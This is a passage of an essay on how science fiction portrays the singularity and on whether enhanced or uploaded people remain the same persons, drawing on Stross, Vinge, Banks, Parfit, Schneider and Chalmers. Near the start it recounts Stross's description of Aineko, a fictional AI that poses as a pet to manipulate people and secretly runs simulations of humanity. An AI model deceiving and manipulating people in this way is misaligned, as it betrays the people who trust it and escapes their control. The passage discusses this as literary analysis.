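Stross then joined the discussion and said the book was much less optimistic than the post suggested. He wrote that by the eighth chapter, most of humanity is dead and the rest are refugees. Aineko, the narrator, is an AI that looks like a pet because this makes people easier to manipulate. The human "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons.

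The text partly supports him. In the last chapter a character recognises the cat as the avatar of "a posthuman demiurge". The death toll is less clear, since a bulletin in the eighth chapter still counts at least six billion people, most of them on an Earth that the posthumans haven't yet dismantled. The blogger had read the novel but had either missed or forgotten the point about Aineko.

The same scenes, with the same names and family quarrels, could describe either a future in which people survived or one in which a machine kept models of them. Whether a simulation could be the same person is a separate question. Readers who feel that the characters have survived are trusting the narrator, Aineko, who has reasons to mislead them.

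### Vinge's sudden and slow versions

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers exploring an ancient data archive believe they are browsing safely, but they revive a hostile superintelligence that kills them. Society has no intermediate steps to get used to.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that a huge supply of computing power carries society beyond human understanding in *Accelerando*, whereas an algorithm does so in Vinge's novel. Another replied that the algorithm can run only because of where the archive is. In Vinge's galaxy, the further out people travel, the more advanced their technology can be, and the researchers had reached a region where superintelligence is possible. Civilisations migrate outward toward that region, so a gradual process leads up to the sudden event.

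The same geography protects everyone else, because superintelligences can't function in the regions where lesser minds live. Most superintelligences also disappear within a couple of decades. Without some rule like this, Vinge would have had no human characters left to write about.

Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) comes closer to a human pace. It is set in 2025, among people who wear computers in their clothes and see the output on contact lenses. Robert Gu, a celebrated poet, recovers from Alzheimer's disease and goes back to school with teenagers to learn how to use these computers. He learns, with some difficulty, but his gift for poetry doesn't return, and an aptitude for technology takes its place. The real 2025 ended without the cure, and hardly anyone wears such lenses. A bigger limitation is that the novel stops before the singularity. Vinge made the first stage of amplification feel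 liveable, but that gives little reason to expect the same of later stages.

### How the Culture keeps its humans

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels go much further, depicting people who remain recognisable while living alongside vastly greater minds. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) described a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species, founded as a loose federation and about nine thousand years old. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains that the Culture depends on the Minds, artificial intelligences of almost unlimited power that govern its worlds. Its human citizens can live for 400 years and never have to work.

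If this were a likely outcome, a singularity could leave people much as they are, however fast it came. But Banks had to arrange several things to get it. He abolished scarcity. In a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* quotes, the Culture can produce so much that money is irrelevant. He also gave the Minds feelings. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, finds that they share highly developed emotions with the humans, which makes it easier to believe that they'd want human company. And he changed the people. According to io9's *Iain M. Banks*, he suggested genetic modification when he discussed how we might become like the Culture, and mentioned genes for xenophobia. Most of his citizens also don't ask for far greater intelligence, although they could apparently have it.

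Banks himself raises the obvious objection through an opponent of the Culture, who expects the Minds to notice one day "how wasteful and inefficient the humans in the Culture themselves were" (quoted by the LessWrong commenter conscious bob). The Minds can keep looking after people because no rival overtakes them for doing so. In *Accelerando* the technology is much the same, but the strongest minds have to compete with rivals that can overtake them, and people lose.

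People could stay recognisable and still lose control. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the humans are closer to pets than to independent agents, since the Minds could do everything better, including the secret missions that occupy Banks's heroes. This seems a fair description of the humans' power but a less fair one of their lives, because citizens can leave the Culture whenever they like, and many do.

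### The Jetsons fallacy

In *Star Wars* and *The Jetsons*, people live among sophisticated machines, but their brains are the same as ours. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) call this the "Jetsons Fallacy", Bess's term for the assumption that machines will advance while the human brain changes only at the slow pace of Darwinian evolution. They think AI will probably transform people's mental abilities as well as their surroundings.

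This is a good warning about a hidden assumption, but the picture in *The Jetsons* could still be roughly right for a while. If AI keeps improving much faster than people do, the next few decades may bring extraordinary machines while people's brains stay much like their grandparents'. Turner and Schneider themselves don't claim that AI-based brain enhancements will be common in the 2020s.

The opposite mistake is to imagine enhanced people alongside unchanged machines. A future in which people slowly raise their own intelligence over several generations is believable only if computers stop improving for most of that time.

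### The stories writers can tell

Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the singularity approaching. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unknowable things millions of years away, but now their own reasoning implied that such things would arrive soon.

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) imagines a singularity through human enhancement but doesn't show it happening. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, describes how its characters wake from suspended animation after fifty million years and find everybody else gone. One of them reasons that by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, and that within a century or so they had goals that nobody from an earlier time could understand. Stephens rejects the idea that the singularity is a "genre-killer", because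 writers have treated it as a flexible metaphor for present hopes and anxieties. If he is right, we may learn more from their novels about the early twenty-first century than about the future.

Readers need characters they can understand and events slow enough to follow. Writers who take superintelligence seriously therefore leave it offstage, confine it to another part of the galaxy, give it the body of a cat, or make it fond of people. The New Atlantis sees a related effect in Banks's novels, which dwell on cruelty and unfulfilled desire partly because he had to find stories in a contented society.

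Science fiction could badly distort a reader's expectations if futures with recognisable people in them are easier to turn into readable novels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that recognisable people survive in 10 out of 100 possible futures. If writers can make readable novels from all 10 of those, but from only one in 30 of the other 90, they will produce 13 novels, and people will survive in 10 of them, or 77%. A reader who judged by those novels would think survival more than seven times as likely as it was.

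The same bias affects how fast disasters unfold in fiction, since a slow one gives the characters time to argue about it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, quotes Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, since this wouldn't be much fun to watch.

### Evidence and thought experiments

Even after correcting for these biases, a novel isn't a forecast because, as Yudkowsky points out, stories contain no probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or give three outcomes with a percentage for each, but a novelist has to choose one. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If each of the eight steps between *Accelerando*'s nine chapters had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance.

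Yudkowsky himself once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would raise intelligence much, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, who doesn't seem very powerful despite being the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's abilities.

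He allows that Vinge's choice might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, though writers have many other reasons for their choices. Writers' expectations also change. According to HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, Stross said when *Accelerando* appeared that he saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. In his LessWrong reply, he called himself "something of a skeptic". In a 2023 passage on Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that science-fiction authors are "not futurists" but "entertainers".

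Fiction works better as a thought experiment. Turner and Schneider use a short one, in which a clinic in 2045 is expected to offer a package called Merge, which would gradually move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They take the technology as given and ask whether the customer would survive it, so they don't need to show that such a clinic is likely. A novel can do this at greater length, which is useful because the novelist has to decide what happens to the parents and who can't afford to join in.

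A single conceivable case is also enough to refute a general claim. *Accelerando* is a counterexample to the claim that a change can't be a catastrophe for the people who go through it if each step feels natural to them. Amber's implants feel natural, and humanity still loses nearly everything. The counterexample holds even if the story has only a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Similarly, the Culture is a counterexample to the claim that far greater minds must, as a matter of logic, destroy or abandon lesser ones.

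But a counterexample works only if each step plausibly follows from the last, and a novelist can hide a weak step by starting the next chapter ten years later. Amber is a teenager with implants in one chapter, and in the next, computers have replaced the planet Mercury. A forecaster would have to explain who paid for that, how they did it and why nobody stopped them.

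## What would make an enhanced person the same person?

Most people who buy an enhancement would expect to be around afterwards to enjoy it. Merge, Turner and Schneider's imagined five-year transfer of a customer's mind to the cloud, gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the clinic keeps its promises, and something in a data centre ends up with the customer's memories, talks as she did and thinks far faster. She may have become much more intelligent, or she may have died and a more intelligent being taken over her life. Her family and the being in the cloud might never notice the difference.

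### Existing, surviving and feeling like oneself

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, rather than being exactly alike. Two new coins may match in every detail and still be two coins. If you point to a child in an old class photograph and say "That's me", you claim to be numerically identical with someone who differs from you in almost every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses the photograph example to introduce the question of persistence, which is what has to be true of a past or future being for it to be you.

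People also say that a friend "isn't the same person" since her divorce. They mean that the traits that made her who she was have changed. The remark assumes numerical identity, because she must still exist in order to have changed. A person's own sense of who they are can also be wrong. A man who believes he is Napoleon may feel entirely like himself. After Merge, the being in the cloud would have the customer's memories and habits, so it would presumably feel like her and say so. Turner and Schneider point out that a mere duplicate would believe the same thing, so asking the being can't establish whether it is her.

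Surviving usually means continuing to exist, but philosophers also ask what matters in survival, or why people care about their own future in a way they don't care about anyone else's. The encyclopedia gives an example. Surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head, and whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both completely selfish, which of you should pay? The obvious answer is whoever will be in pain. But some philosophers think you could have a selfish reason to care about someone who isn't strictly you, provided they inherit your mind. If so, Merge might give a customer everything she wanted from survival even if she no longer existed.

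### What each theory requires of Merge

| What a person is | What Merge would have to preserve | Is the being in the cloud the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| A brain or a living body | That brain or body | No, at any speed |
| A soul | The soul's tie to the new hardware | Nobody could tell |
| A chain of psychological links | Memories, beliefs, intentions, character | Perhaps, unless the links have to run through the original brain |
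| A life with a story | The same links, and the customer's story of her life | Perhaps |
| Nothing, because there is no self | Nothing | There is no customer to survive |

On the brain view, thinking depends on a particular brain and can't transfer to other material. At some point in the five years, too little of the customer's brain would remain, and she would die. Stretching Merge over fifty years would only delay her death.

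*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) quotes Kurzweil's argument against this view. He says that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, so a person must be more like the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. This is a good reason not to identify yourself with one collection of atoms, but a weaker reason not to identify yourself with your brain. A brain remains the same living organ while its molecules are replaced, whereas no living brain is left at the end of Merge.

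A related view holds that we are organisms. On this view, if doctors kept the customer's body alive after her mental functions had left it, she would still exist, unconscious in a hospital bed, while the being in the cloud talked to her children.

Believers in souls could accept or refuse Merge. They would need some reason to think that a soul stays with a mind that changes hardware. It's hard to see what would count as evidence for this, and slowing the process down wouldn't provide any.

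On psychological views, a person continues to exist when a later being inherits enough of her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that supporters disagree about whether this inheritance requires some physical continuity. Those who think it must happen through the original brain should reject Merge at any speed, as a believer in the brain view would. Other supporters can accept Merge if the copying is faithful.

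Many transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go far beyond present human limits, are in this more permissive group. In Kurzweil's version, which he calls patternism, a mind is like a program, so it can move from a brain to a computer as software moves between machines. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation. It has no location and nothing happens to it, whereas people act in the world and live through time. A patternist could reply that a person is a program running on some machine, not the program itself. But then something has to make the run on the computer a continuation of the run in the brain, rather than a new run of the same program, and the comparison with software doesn't explain what that is.

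Merge would also augment the mind it moves, so patternists need to know how much augmentation a pattern can survive. Schneider thinks the extreme cases are clear. Repairing ageing cells preserves the pattern, and erasing someone's childhood destroys it. Other changes fall in between, such as deleting a few bad chess habits, adding a memory chip to get through law school, or erasing all memory of a failed relationship. She suspects that becoming superintelligent would involve many of these intermediate changes, and patternism has no rule for deciding which ones preserve the pattern.

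Narrative views require psychological links, but also a story that orders a person's life and picks out what was important in it. Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, describes these views as defining the unity of a person's life as the unity of a narrative. She and the philosopher Anthony Rudd are two of their best-known defenders. On these views, a man who thinks he is Napoleon is not Napoleon, because he has a story but no psychological links to Napoleon's life.

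A customer could meet this condition if she could describe Merge as part of her own life story, something she chose for reasons she still understands. But the cloud service might compose that story for her. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, in which software edits pictures from wearable cameras into a sort of visual diary. They suggest that people who rely on lifelogs may stop composing their own stories and let the software do it. They leave open whether this weakens identity or whether a story written with such help is good enough. If a strict narrative test requires people to compose their own stories, Merge could fail it even if it copied every memory perfectly.

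If the self doesn't exist, as the Buddha and Hume argued in different ways, Merge can't destroy it. A customer could then decide on other grounds, such as whether the being in the cloud would be happy.

Philosophers disagree widely about what makes someone the same person over time. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. About 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view and 15% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both, while 27% gave some other answer. Respondents could choose more than one. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 35% thought the traveller would survive and 40% thought she would die. Fewer chose survival than chose a psychological view, so some supporters of that view probably think survival requires more than accurate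 copying. The survey did not ask about a five-year process, and its response rate was only 23%.

### Connectedness and continuity

In the simplest psychological theory, memory is the test of identity, so you are the same person as whoever had the experiences you remember. Thomas Reid found the flaw in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

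Derek Parfit (1973), the British philosopher whose work dominates this subject, dealt with such cases by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later act, or different expressions of a lasting character trait. It comes in degrees, because two stages of a life can share many of these links or few. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. The general may not remember the orchard, but if on every day of his life he remembered the day before, an unbroken chain of memories connects him to the boy.

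Parfit later suggested that connectedness is strong if, over any day, a person keeps at least half as many direct links as nearly everybody does. He admitted that no exact figure could be right. Continuity is then an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

Suppose Merge works in steps, and each step preserves 95% of the customer's remaining links to her original self. After two steps she has 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. After 13 she has 51%, and after 14 she has 49%. If we apply the one-half threshold to the whole chain, she is then no longer strongly connected to her original self, although the connection between each stage and the next is far above the threshold. Monthly steps over five years would total 60, well past the 14 it takes to fall below one-half.

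| Links preserved at each step | Steps until fewer than half remain | Links remaining after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 14 | 5% |
| 99% | 69 | 55% |

On the psychological view, the customer with 5% of her links is still the same person, because the chain never breaks. Similarly, most adults have far fewer links to themselves twenty years ago than to themselves yesterday, and we still regard them as the same people.

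The model counts all links equally, though ceasing to love your daughter is a much greater loss than forgetting a phone number. It also assumes that every link is equally at risk at each step, but people go over their important memories again and again, which makes those memories less likely to be lost. If every step preserved the same half of the customer's links, at least half would survive any number of steps. The model doesn't include how long a step takes, so we can't use it to judge whether a slower Merge would be safer.

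The model also allows links only to be lost, whereas an enhancement might restore them. Turner and Schneider give the example of a woman with Alzheimer's disease who uses a device to recover memories she would otherwise have lost for good. By Parfit's measure, the device makes her more connected to her past. But Turner and Schneider also worry that a chip giving instant access to thousands of old memories would tempt people to live in the past.

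### Could something other than identity matter?

Parfit's best-known conclusion is that numerical identity isn't what we should care about. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he reaches it by imagining an operation on identical triplets, himself and two brothers. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains.

1. If surgeons moved his whole brain into one brother's healthy body, he would survive. It would be like a heart transplant on a larger scale.
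2. People have survived strokes and injuries that put half the brain out of action. So he would also survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. (He assumes that his two halves have the same abilities.)
3. Now the surgeons transplant both halves, one into each brother. Two people wake up, and each remembers Parfit's life and has his character.

If both transplants succeed, the patient can't be both of the resulting people, since they could move to different countries and one day play tennis against each other as strangers. Nothing would make him one of them rather than the other. The remaining possibility is that he is neither and has ceased to exist. But Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since each transplant would have saved the patient if the other had failed.

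Parfit accepts that neither man produced by his division would be him, but denies that dividing is anything like dying. He argues that his relation to each man contains everything that ordinary survival contains, so that relation must be what matters, rather than identity, though the two usually go together. He compares people who regard division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double their lifespan. He also thinks there is no hidden fact about where he went. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could know everything that happened without deciding whether the old party had ended or continued as one of the new ones.

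The case is extremely artificial. Parfit expects that surgeons will never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, though he considers this only a technical obstacle. He gets some support from patients whose surgeons cut the fibres between their hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Tests suggested that these patients had two separate streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other.

Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, still defend the importance of identity. Someone could also accept what Parfit says about the divided brain and draw a narrower conclusion from it. Perhaps identity stops mattering when a person has two equally good successors, but still matters in ordinary life and in a Merge that produces only one successor.

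Parfit thought connectedness more important than continuity. If he is right, a customer should worry less about whether the being in the cloud will be her and more about how much of her mind it will have. She might then be unhappy with a result that preserves her identity. In the monthly version of Merge with 95% steps, for example, the chain is unbroken but 95% of the direct links are gone.

### What if there are two of them?

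A program in the cloud is easy to copy. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* presents regular backups as an advantage, since the operators could restart a person after an accident. But backups are a serious problem for a psychological theory of identity.

*Survival, AI, and cognitive enhancement*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, uses two cases to suggest that a digital copy of a person isn't that person. In the first, Caleb watches a machine build a digital version of him, DigiCaleb, without harming him. DigiCaleb has his memories, but Caleb couldn't swallow cyanide and expect to carry on as DigiCaleb. In the second, Emily has the same procedure, except that the machine destroys her body just before DigiEmily appears. DigiEmily is related to Emily just as DigiCaleb is to Caleb, so if Caleb isn't his copy, it seems that Emily isn't hers and has died.

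Supporters of psychological theories often respond by adding a rule against branching. A later being is you if it is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. Emily then survives, because she has only one successor, and Caleb doesn't become DigiCaleb. But the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that whether a future person is you should depend only on how that person is related to you, not on what happens to anyone else. He also thought that identity is too important to depend on a trivial fact.

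The rule breaks both requirements. In Parfit's illustration, one machine destroys his body and another builds a replica of him on Mars. Under the rule, the replica is Parfit. Scientists near Jupiter later use the same data to make a second replica. The man on Mars then stops being Parfit, although he notices nothing and nobody has touched him. With Merge, a technician who started the wrong backup could end a customer's existence mid-conversation.

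Parfit describes David Lewis's solution, which is that if somebody is going to divide, there were two people all along who shared their early stages, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, nobody ceases to exist when the second copy starts. But we also can't count the people in a room without knowing what will happen to them later, so one signature on the Merge contract might turn out to belong to two customers, or to twenty.

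Schneider goes too far when she takes duplication as proof that having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person, and when she calls the belief that you would survive as a replica flatly contradictory. Her argument relies on the principle that another creature's life or death can't affect whether a replica is you, which supporters of the no-branching rule deny. Still, that denial is uncomfortable, and the duplication problem is probably the best reason for a would-be customer to hesitate, even if she has no attachment to her biological brain.

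### Would anyone be at home in the cloud?

The being in the cloud could be conscious without being the customer, since it might have rich experiences and still be somebody new. Turner and Schneider doubt that a being that produced all the right words but had no experiences would count as a person, let alone the same one.

They think consciousness will be the easier of the two to investigate. Schneider has proposed a chip test, in which surgeons would remove a small piece of tissue from a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of conscious experience and replace it with a chip designed to do the same work. If the patient then reported that, say, part of her visual experience had disappeared, and engineers couldn't make any chip of that type work, this would suggest that the chip's material isn't suitable for consciousness. If a chip restored an experience that a patient had lost to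 brain damage, that could be evidence that the material is suitable.

A patient could pass this test even if her experience had changed. A chip that perfectly replaced the tissue would send the same signals to the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, so she would say that everything looked normal either way. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the chip might simply be a bad copy. The test could therefore reveal some unsuitable materials, but a pass would mainly show that the chip does the same job as the tissue. Even a completely reliable test for consciousness wouldn't tell a Merge customer whether she would remain the same person, because the enhanced person could be conscious without being her.

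### Humility and the transhumanist reply

Given this disagreement, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They think customers shouldn't risk their lives on one theory of identity, especially one they learned from the company selling the product. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration should make sellers disclose the dispute, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They compare this to genetic testing, where many American hospitals require patients to see a counsellor first. They also prefer devices that support intact brain tissue to devices that replace it. A customer who followed this advice could still become much more intelligent, but she couldn't complete Merge.

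Transhumanists can reply that people are less stable, even without enhancement, than such caution implies. Kurzweil starts by observing that he is constantly changing. The *Transhumanist FAQ* says it is widely accepted that people survive if certain patterns last, such as their memories, values and emotional dispositions, and if their earlier stages help to cause their later ones. An eighty-year-old woman has a different body and different beliefs from the baby she once was, and almost none of the same concerns. If she survived those changes, transhumanists can argue, she could also survive five years of Merge.

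This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks great change is enough to end a person, but it doesn't show that Merge is safe. An ordinary life has both a psychological chain and a living brain from beginning to end, so we can't tell from people's survival which of the two it depends on. Merge would keep the chain but discard the brain. The FAQ concedes that philosophers haven't resolved the problem to general satisfaction.

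The sociologist James Hughes, another transhumanist, goes further and accepts that there is no self. A customer who really believed this would have nothing to fear from Merge, but she would also lose the usual reason for buying it, because there would be no self to benefit.

Humility would also disadvantage some customers more than others. A healthy woman of thirty who completes Merge risks about fifty years of life on a disputed theory, while someone with a month to live risks only that month and might reasonably accept the same odds.

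## Does a slower change preserve a person better?

Under most theories of identity, a person's survival doesn't depend on whether Merge takes five years or an afternoon, even though the slower transfer sounds less like dying. Some philosophers argue that sudden change is worse in itself, even if it produces exactly the same person, and others think it is less likely to preserve the person at all.

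### Effort and the pill

One defence of slow change starts from the feeling that shortcuts are cheating. Many people think someone who improves herself through hard work has done something better than someone who gets the same result from a pill. The Uehiro Centre's *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, examines what might justify this view. The difficulty itself can't justify it, because then we could make any achievement more valuable by making it needlessly harder. A person deserves credit for taking a hard path when there is no other, but choosing it is foolish if an easy path would give her the same knowledge, virtues and results.

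The blogger's answer is that value can depend on how the stages of a life are linked:

1. The value of what exists now can depend on what existed before. If an alien of equal moral worth suddenly replaced you, there would seem to be a loss, even though the alien was worth as much as you.
2. Psychological continuity is one of the links that matter. One person who lives for 365 days seems to have something that 365 people who live for a day each don't.
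3. Someone who plans to become better and works at it has more intentions, deliberations and desires linking her old self to her new one than someone who happens to take a pill.
4. The same improvement is therefore worth more when a person reaches it gradually.

The main example is a racist who slowly comes to care equally about people of every race, through reflection, experience and moral argument. Each stage of his thinking grows out of the one before. If he took a combination of drugs instead, a non-racist version of him would suddenly take his place. The blogger argues that the sudden change is closer to death and the slow one closer to a long life, but doesn't claim that the drugs would kill him.

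The first two steps are plausible, but they concern only the difference between having some links and having none. The alien shares nothing with you, whereas a racist who takes the drugs keeps his childhood memories, his marriage and most of his opinions. It also doesn't follow that more links always mean more value. A man who reviews his plans every ten minutes has more intentions connecting him to yesterday than the rest of us do, but he doesn't seem better off.

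The third step depends on comparing a careful planner with someone who "simply happens to take a pill". A racist could instead spend two years recognising his prejudice, failing to overcome it and deciding to try the pill. Taking it would then fulfil a long-held intention, and many of the links missing from the first case would be present.

The claim that both routes produce exactly the same person is also puzzling, because the man who reformed slowly remembers doing so. To give him the same mind, the drugs would have to add false memories of years of reflection. Without those memories, the two results differ, and perhaps that difference explains why we prefer the slow route. The blogger could reply that a real memory is worth more than a false one that feels identical, because only the real one has the right history. That reply is consistent, but anyone who cares only about the result will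 not accept it.

Even if the argument succeeds, the pill might be the better choice. If the racist manages a shop and takes ten years to reform, he may turn away good applicants because of their race for much of that time. The loss of continuity has to be weighed against such harms, and the argument doesn't establish how bad that loss is.

### Four meanings of "gradual"

The slow reform is gradual in four ways. It takes more calendar time, passes through more intermediate stages, moves in smaller steps, and happens through the man's own reasons. In other cases, some of these features occur without the others.

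| How the racist changes | Takes years | Many stages | Small steps | Through his own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pill he happens to take | No | No | No | No |
| A drug someone hides in his food for ten years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One conversation that convinces him | No | No | No | Yes |
| A pill he chooses after two years of thought | Only the decision | Only the decision | No | Partly |

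The hidden drug is gradual in three of the four ways, but if he found out about it, he would probably feel that someone had tampered with him. After the conversation, he would say he had changed his mind. I think the conversation preserves him better. If so, he is preserved in the original example mostly because he changed for his own reasons, and the years matter mainly because reasoning usually takes time.

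We can test the other three meanings with the chain of 14 steps, each of which preserves 95% of a customer's remaining links to her original self. She finishes with 49% of her links whether the clinic takes one step a day for 14 days or one step a year for 14 years, if we ignore whatever else she would forget in 14 years. If the clinic kept her unconscious between steps, the only difference would be that her body was older at the end of the slower schedule.

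If the patient is awake between steps, a year could give her time to notice that she no longer enjoys her friends, ask her husband whether he has noticed too, and cancel the next step. A day might not be enough. The longer schedule helps her only if she can still judge what has happened and the clinic lets her stop.

Smaller steps don't save any links either, if the total change stays the same.

| Number of steps | Links preserved at each step | Links left at the end |
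|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 70% | 49% |
| 14 | 95% | 49% |
| 140 | 99.5% | 49% |

Intermediate steps affect whether the chain breaks. If a strong connection requires at least half the links, a single step that keeps 49% of them breaks the chain, but two steps that each keep 70% leave it intact, even though the end result is the same. A psychological theory that takes this threshold literally implies that the customer's survival could depend on whether a technician paused for a minute halfway through, which is hard to believe.

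Parfit's version avoids this result because he measured strong connections over a day. Two steps a minute apart count as one large change, and so do all 14 steps if the clinic performs them in one afternoon. Calendar time therefore matters, but only because Parfit chose the day as his unit, when he could have chosen an hour or a week.

### A mind that runs faster than ours

An emulated mind running at about 365 times normal speed would experience 14 years in 14 days of outside time. If a clinic changed her once a day, she would experience a year between changes, giving her as much time to deliberate as an ordinary person on the 14-year schedule. The argument for gradual change is therefore an argument for more experience between steps, which a fast mind can have within a few days.

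According to the caption to an illustration in the Uehiro Centre post, exponential improvements may do harm if there are fewer stages of the person for each improvement. This can easily happen to someone who thinks at a constant speed. If doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, she lives through about 3,650 days during the first but only about 910 during the third. But in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, the designers speed up too, so every doubling takes two years of their own time. A person who accelerated in this way would have as many stages per improvement as before, although her family might see her change beyond recognition over a weekend.

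The blogger counts rapidly self-improving brain emulations among the disruptive technologies because their improvements would be abrupt "from a human perspective". That abruptness may be a problem for humans, but it isn't yet a reason to think the emulated person has lost continuity with her earlier self.

Her relationships could still suffer. If her daughter phoned once a day, the emulation would wait a subjective year between calls, and a five-minute call would last about 30 hours for her. She could slow down to talk, but she would do most of her deliberating without anyone who knew her before. An ordinary person on the 14-year schedule could ask her family about each change as it happened.

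### Wiley and Koene's chain from slow to instant

Some people would accept gradual replacement, in which surgeons exchange the brain's neurons for artificial equivalents a few at a time, but would refuse scan-and-copy, in which a machine destroys the brain while recording the whole of it and then builds an artificial one from the recording. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to accept one and refuse the other. Wiley and Koene both work for organisations that promote brain preservation or emulation. They assume that the technology is perfect and that both methods produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom.

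The argument uses an intermediate case called instantaneous replacement. In it, billions of tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns to do the job of one neuron. Then somebody flips a master switch, and the devices take over from all the neurons at once.

Wiley and Koene first compare gradual replacement with scan-and-copy, which differs most obviously in building the new brain somewhere else, perhaps across the room. But gradual replacement also moves each neuron's function, by about 10 to 100 microns, because a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. If distance matters to identity, then either the patient stops surviving beyond some exact distance, or identity fades as distance grows. In the first case, a patient might survive a move of 93 centimetres but die in a move of 94. In the second, a new brain near the operating table might be 80% the patient and an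 identical one by the door only 30%, with some new person making up the rest. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

They also point out that the tiny jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The total for 86 billion neurons is between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, but adding the jumps together is a weak argument. If 10,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre to the left, nobody has travelled five kilometres. The total is also unnecessary, because one small jump is enough to show that both methods involve some movement.

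The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider think such movement is a serious problem for uploading. In a 2012 passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that a person would have to go instantly from brain to computer, which is "oddly discontinuous" because nobody could trace the journey step by step. Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location, so they don't have to travel anywhere. Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual replacement, which might seem to avoid the objection, because they think it raises the same issues. Both pairs therefore agree that either the fast and slow methods both preserve the person or neither does. Wiley and Koene think both do, while Corabi and Schneider doubt that either does.

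The second half of the argument compares replacing the brain's neurons all at once with replacing them slowly. Surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, or a million every second to finish in one day. If the patient survives the 100-day version but dies when everything happens at once, then between those speeds there must again be either a cutoff or a gradual decline in how fully the patient survives. Wiley and Koene accept that identity can come in degrees over an ordinary life, because an old man's mind differs from the one he had as a boy. Here, however, the finished brain is the same at every speed. They think we should prefer the simpler theory that speed has no effect, since no measurement of the finished brain could detect one.

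A critic might compare this to the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas people dispute whether slow replacement differs from instant replacement. They are right about that, but the lack of a sharp line between slow and instant replacement shouldn't much worry someone who has a separate reason to think they differ.

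Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that anyone survives either procedure. Wiley and Koene hope readers will become more confident that a person can survive scan-and-copy, but a reader who is sure that scan-and-copy kills the person could use the same reasoning to reject gradual replacement.

It also doesn't address much of the case about the racist. Wiley and Koene ask whether the resulting person is the same one, while the blogger asks whether the way a person changes affects how much the result is worth. Speed could affect that value without affecting identity. Perfect uploading also preserves every memory and intention, so it breaks no obvious links that a slower schedule would preserve. The argument for gradual improvement applies more naturally to treatments that change what a person thinks and wants.

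### One per cent a month

Chalmers makes the best-known case for gradual uploading. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with silicon circuits that do the same job. It is hard to see how replacing 1% could turn Dave into someone else, and if he is still Dave after each month, he is still Dave at the end. A critic who thinks 1% is too much can imagine smaller pieces, down to a single neuron. If losing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our noticing.

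Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no point at which it clearly stops working. This takes him most of the way along Wiley and Koene's second spectrum, but he is less sure about the limit, where everything happens at once. If Dave stays awake and surgeons replace only a few neurons at a time, his consciousness should continue from each moment to the next, and so through the whole operation. Chalmers considers this continuity very strong evidence of survival, but the evidence is less secure when large parts of the brain change between one moment and the next.

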